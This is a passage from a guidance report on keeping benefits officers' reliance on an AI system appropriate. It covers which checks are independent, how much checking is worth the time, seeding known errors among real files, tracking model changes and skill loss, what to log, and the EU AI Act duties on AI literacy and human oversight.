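Each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the last. With one setting of a formula from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), one unit of effort catches 67% of errors, two units catch 80% and three catch 86%. If a unit is five minutes and a missed error wastes 20 hours, total time is lowest when the checker spends about three minutes on a file with a 1% chance of error and 15 minutes on one with a 10% chance, so ten times the risk justifies only about five times the checking.

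### Ranking the checks by independence

A check is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. The list below ranks five checks from least to most independent, based on what each shares with the first answer. No experiment described here compared all five.

| Check | What it shares with the first answer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Another run | The model, the wording and the documents | Answers that depend on chance |
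| A reworded question | The model and the documents | Answers that depend on phrasing |
| A different model | The documents and probably some training data | Errors peculiar to one model |
| The source document | Sometimes the system's choice of page | Invented or misread facts |
| A colleague who has not seen the answer | The file and the office's habits | Missed evidence and misapplied rules |

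Another run takes little effort, but it cannot reveal a systematic error. In the earlier example with 100 cases, one run gives about 18.5 wrong answers. A second run gives a different answer in only 6.8 of those cases, and also in 6.8 of the cases the first run got right. Most of the other 11.7 errors are systematic.

If a run takes one minute and officers then spend 10 minutes on each file where the runs differ, they use about 35 minutes for every error they catch, compared with 54 minutes if they open all 100 files. But relying on the second run leaves 11.7 errors uncaught, and each may take up 20 hours.

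Asking the same model whether its answer is true has a similar weakness. In one test by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B rated a right answer as more likely to be true than a wrong one 76% of the time when its errors varied between samples, but only 63% of the time when it repeated them. Rewording the question removes one influence that the answers share, the phrasing, but leaves the model's gaps in place.

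Different models have different gaps, but those gaps overlap more than the brand names suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both missed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

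Taking a vote among models does not solve this. On the Colombian questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. An office should therefore treat disagreement between models as a reason to open the file, and should not let several weaker models outvote a better one.

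The source document provides a check independent of the model, but only if officers read it. People seldom follow links, so the page should appear beside the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 online participants who judged an AI's fact-checking. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, although they used it less when they also had a written explanation. A cited page shows only what the system cited. If the system missed the employer's letter, an officer who reads only that page will miss it too.

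A colleague can find the letter only by reading the file. A colleague who reads the system's summary instead, or hears its verdict first, is no longer an independent check. This check is also the most expensive, and the colleague may share the office's mistaken reading of a rule, so it is best suited to catching serious errors such as wrongful refusals.

### Time pressure and the cost of checking everything

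Checking 40 files for 10 minutes each would take an officer six hours and 40 minutes. Whether this cancels the benefit of the tool depends on how much time the tool saves. If a decision takes 40 minutes unaided and 15 with the system, a 10-minute check still leaves a saving of 15 minutes. A 25-minute check would use up the whole saving, and the officer may then do better to decide alone and use the system afterwards to look for mistakes.

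Another response is to check selectively. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a policy with two thresholds. A quick check scores every answer, and the software accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest for a thorough check. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards how a simpler policy would have performed in their visual puzzle experiment. The policy accepts the AI's answer when its leading option is well ahead and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves. The policy still needs a fresh test, because the calculation used the same people's answers.

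Selective checking works only if the unchecked answers are safe enough. In the 100-case example, about 12% of the answers on which three runs agreed were wrong. A 10-minute check that catches every error would still save time overall on those files if each error wasted more than about 80 minutes. When the runs agree, an officer could skip the check on a minor decision, but not on one where an error would waste 20 hours. For those decisions, shortening the check saves more time than skipping it. If having the right page on screen cuts the check to two minutes, checking forty files takes 80 minutes.

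Judging first also takes time. Everett and colleagues found that it added about 92 seconds per case among physicians who followed the instructions, which would be about an hour over forty files. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports considerable concern that people rely too heavily on AI when they are rushed or overloaded. This is plausible, but none of the experiments in this section varied the workload to test it.

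Managers who set the workload also decide how many errors get through. Suppose an officer has time to check only 12 of the 40 files, and 5% of the system's answers are wrong. The other 28 files will contain 1.4 errors on average, which will take 28 hours to correct, whereas checking those files would have taken 4 hours and 40 minutes.

When officers don't have time for every check, they should start with those that prevent the most harm per minute. A two-minute check that catches a 5% risk of a 20-hour error saves an hour on average, or 30 minutes per minute of checking. A 10-minute check that catches a 10% risk of a five-hour error saves three minutes per minute of checking, even though the system is twice as likely to be wrong.

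## Keeping reliance appropriate in daily use

Officers who rely on the system appropriately at the end of their training may not do so a year later. The system's errors may become so rare that officers stop noticing them, the supplier may replace the model, and officers may lose some of their skill at deciding claims alone. An agency can check whether they still rely on it appropriately by placing known errors among the daily files and recording how officers respond.

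### When errors become rare

Most of the evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that there is no target.

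Experience does not prevent this. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in these jobs at well below 1%.

An officer who checks an AI system's answers is also looking for something rare. If the system is right on 99% of claims, an officer who handles 100 claims a week will see about one wrong answer in that time. Reading a file differs from scanning an image, though, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a benefits office.

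A more accurate system still lets fewer errors through. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, people missed 3.5 targets per 100 images when half the images contained a target and 0.3 when 1% did. An agency therefore has no reason to retain a poor system just to keep its officers alert. But it can't assume that officers will catch as large a share of the remaining errors as they did in a training session where half the answers were wrong.

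### When the model changes

An update can fix some of a system's errors and introduce others. Because the screen looks the same afterward, officers may keep checking the filing deadline, which the new version applies correctly, and overlook part-time earnings, which it misreads.

To detect an unannounced change, the agency can rerun the same 20 closed claims every week. It should choose claims on which all the stored runs agreed, so that a different answer is unlikely to be due to chance. If an update changes the usual answer on 10% of such claims, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will show it.

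False alarms will happen too. Even if each claim gets its usual answer in 99% of runs, at least one of the 20 will get a stray answer in about 18% of weeks. Staff should therefore run that claim five more times before concluding that the model has changed. A confirmed change is a reason to repeat the full test of how much the answers vary.

### Whether unaided skill fades

Officers need their own judgement when the system is wrong or unavailable. The most direct evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Sánchez describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before and after four centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before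 and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the drop.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

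| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was switched on. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other examinations, so any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone.

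The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary learning may have hidden some loss, especially among the beginners.

A benefits officer who uses the system for most files and works alone on the rest is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. Weighing evidence in a file is a different skill from spotting polyps, so the agency should measure officers' unaided accuracy directly. For example, each officer could decide one file a day without the system. At the decision times assumed earlier, this would take 25 minutes per officer per day. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether regular unaided practice preserves skill,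 but the agency could at least see from these decisions whether unaided accuracy is falling.

### What airports have learned from seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong answer placed among real ones to see whether people catch it. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was a test.

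Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threat images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

Seeding may also help people find real targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

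Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a similar benefit by scattering the extra targets through the task. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays with a T to 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the added displays, students missed fewer of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

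The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the seeded ones. In another experiment, 81 people looked for either a T or an O, and one of these letters made up 80% of the seeded targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. An agency that seeds only missed deadlines may therefore make officers better at spotting missed deadlines but not much better at spotting anything else.

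Becker and colleagues' students also saw far more seeded targets than would be practical in an office. In the first experiment, seeding raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An office whose system is wrong 1% of the time would need about 32 seeded errors for every 100 real files to reach 25%. At a practical rate, seeding can measure how many errors officers catch, but it may not keep them alert.

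Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the projection system, compared with those that did not. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

### Seeding errors in a benefits office

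The proposed steps below adapt the airport method to a benefits office with twelve officers. An agency should try them on a small scale first.

1. Staff collect wrong answers that the system really gave on closed claims with known outcomes. They cover several kinds of error, such as an overlooked letter, an old deadline and an invented fact, and include some claims that the system gets wrong in nearly every run.
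2. They change the names, dates and reference numbers so that the files look current. They prepare an equal number of closed claims with right answers, because officers might otherwise learn that any odd-looking file contains an error.
3. The software gives each officer one file of each kind a week, at random times. For an officer with 100 real files a week, that adds 2% to the workload.
4. The software marks these files in a field that officers cannot see. It refuses to send a letter, make a payment or update another database from any marked file.
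5. As soon as the officer decides, the screen reveals that the file was a test and shows the passage that settles it.

An agency should avoid putting wrong answers on live claims, even though airports add their test images to real bags. If the software failed, a claimant could receive a wrongful refusal. Even if it worked, the wrong answer might influence the officer when deciding the claim again. The agency should test the block in step 4 before it seeds any wrong answers, and a person outside the team should check each day that no marked file has left the office.

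Unrealistic tests give misleading results, because someone who recognises a fake can pass without searching properly. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport, and estimated that 34% of such images looked wrong in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. An agency can ask officers after each seeded file whether they had guessed it was a test, and withdraw files that many of them recognise.

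Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially on missed targets, so that people see what they missed. Their evidence that feedback itself improves detection is weaker. People who got feedback found 75.1% of targets and those without it found 68.0%, but the gap was not clearly larger in the part of the experiment that contained the seeded targets, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

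The agency should tell officers in advance that it seeds errors, but not when. It should also count how often they reject correct answers in the test files, in case the seeding has only made them more suspicious.

### How many seeded errors are needed

Suppose officers caught 80% of seeded errors after their training and the agency wants to know whether this has fallen to 60%. The number needed in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

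n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

So the agency needs about 80 seeded errors in each period. Twelve officers who each get one a week will reach that number in about seven weeks.

If the agency only wants to compare its officers with a fixed standard of 80%, about 40 seeded errors are enough. It could act whenever officers catch 26 or fewer. A team that catches 80% of errors on average would trigger this rule by chance about 2% of the time, and one that catches 60% would trigger it 79% of the time. As in the earlier tests, the agency needs more seeded errors if some officers are consistently more careful than others.

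Results for one officer take much longer to become reliable. After ten seeded errors, about one in eight officers who usually catch 80% will have caught six or fewer, and about one in six who usually catch 60% will have caught eight or more. A low score over ten weeks is a reason to talk to the officer and look at their workload, but too uncertain to justify taking them off the work, which an airport might do.

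### What to log

Seeded errors show how officers handle test files, and logs show what they do with real ones.

| What to log | What it shows |
|---|---|
| First judgement | What the officer would have decided alone |
| The exact run shown, with the model version, question and documents | What advice the officer saw, which a later run might not reproduce |
| Any further runs | Whether the officer kept asking until the system agreed |
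| Checks made, such as pages opened or calls to an employer | Whether the officer looked at independent evidence |
| Final decision and reasons | Whether the officer accepted, changed or rejected the answer |
| Later outcome | Whether the decision was right |

The first judgement, the run, the final decision and the outcome together give the two reliance ratios. If recording a first judgement on every file takes too long, officers can record one on a random sample of files.

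Appeals give a biased picture of outcomes, because claimants who get money by mistake rarely appeal. A senior officer should therefore decide a random sample of closed claims again, without seeing the first decision or the system's answer.

An acceptance rate is hard to interpret on its own. If officers reject 10% of answers in January and 4% in June, the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. If they also opened fewer pages and caught a smaller share of the errors planted to test them, that would suggest they had stopped checking.

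The software should collect all this automatically. The US Congress's audit office reported that airports failed to send complete results from threat image projection to the national database, partly because of incompatible software (GAO, 2016). This limited how well the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could use the results to improve training. The TSA has since fixed the problem.

### When to retrain

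The need for refresher training depends more on what has changed than on whether a year has passed. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, recommends in its guidance *AI literacy* that organisations evaluate their training regularly and offer refreshers when AI systems or their uses change. The table lists more specific triggers that a benefits office could use.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
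| New model version, or a confirmed change on the weekly claims | Repeat the variation test and replace lessons that no longer hold |
| New law, form or standard question | Add claims that depend on the change and teach any new weakness |
| Officers catch 26 or fewer of 40 seeded errors | Check workload and staffing first, then practise on the kinds of error they missed |
| Officers reject many more right answers in test files | Teach what the system does well |
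| Unaided accuracy falls | Give officers more files to decide alone |

Workload comes before retraining in the third row because officers who have no time to open the file will miss errors no matter how well they understand the system.

### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets a rule on AI literacy for providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work. The rule covers all AI systems and already applies, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened it in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering each person's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they use the system. They do not have to guarantee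 that anyone reaches a specific level.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the literacy duty began on 2 August 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur says in its guidance that the law requires no standard course or certificate, but it recommends recording the content, length and participants of any training. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. An agency could probably comply with a course that teaches officers facts about AI without improving their decisions, so it would still need to test whether they rely on AI appropriately.

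The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that people may follow the output without thinking or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

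Article 14 does not mention under-reliance or require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it will be hard to enforce. An officer who knows about automation bias may still have too many files to check.

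According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, tell affected workers and claimants about its use, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Appeals can take longer, so a benefits office should keep its logs until the time for appeal has passed, if data protection law allows. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

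Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.
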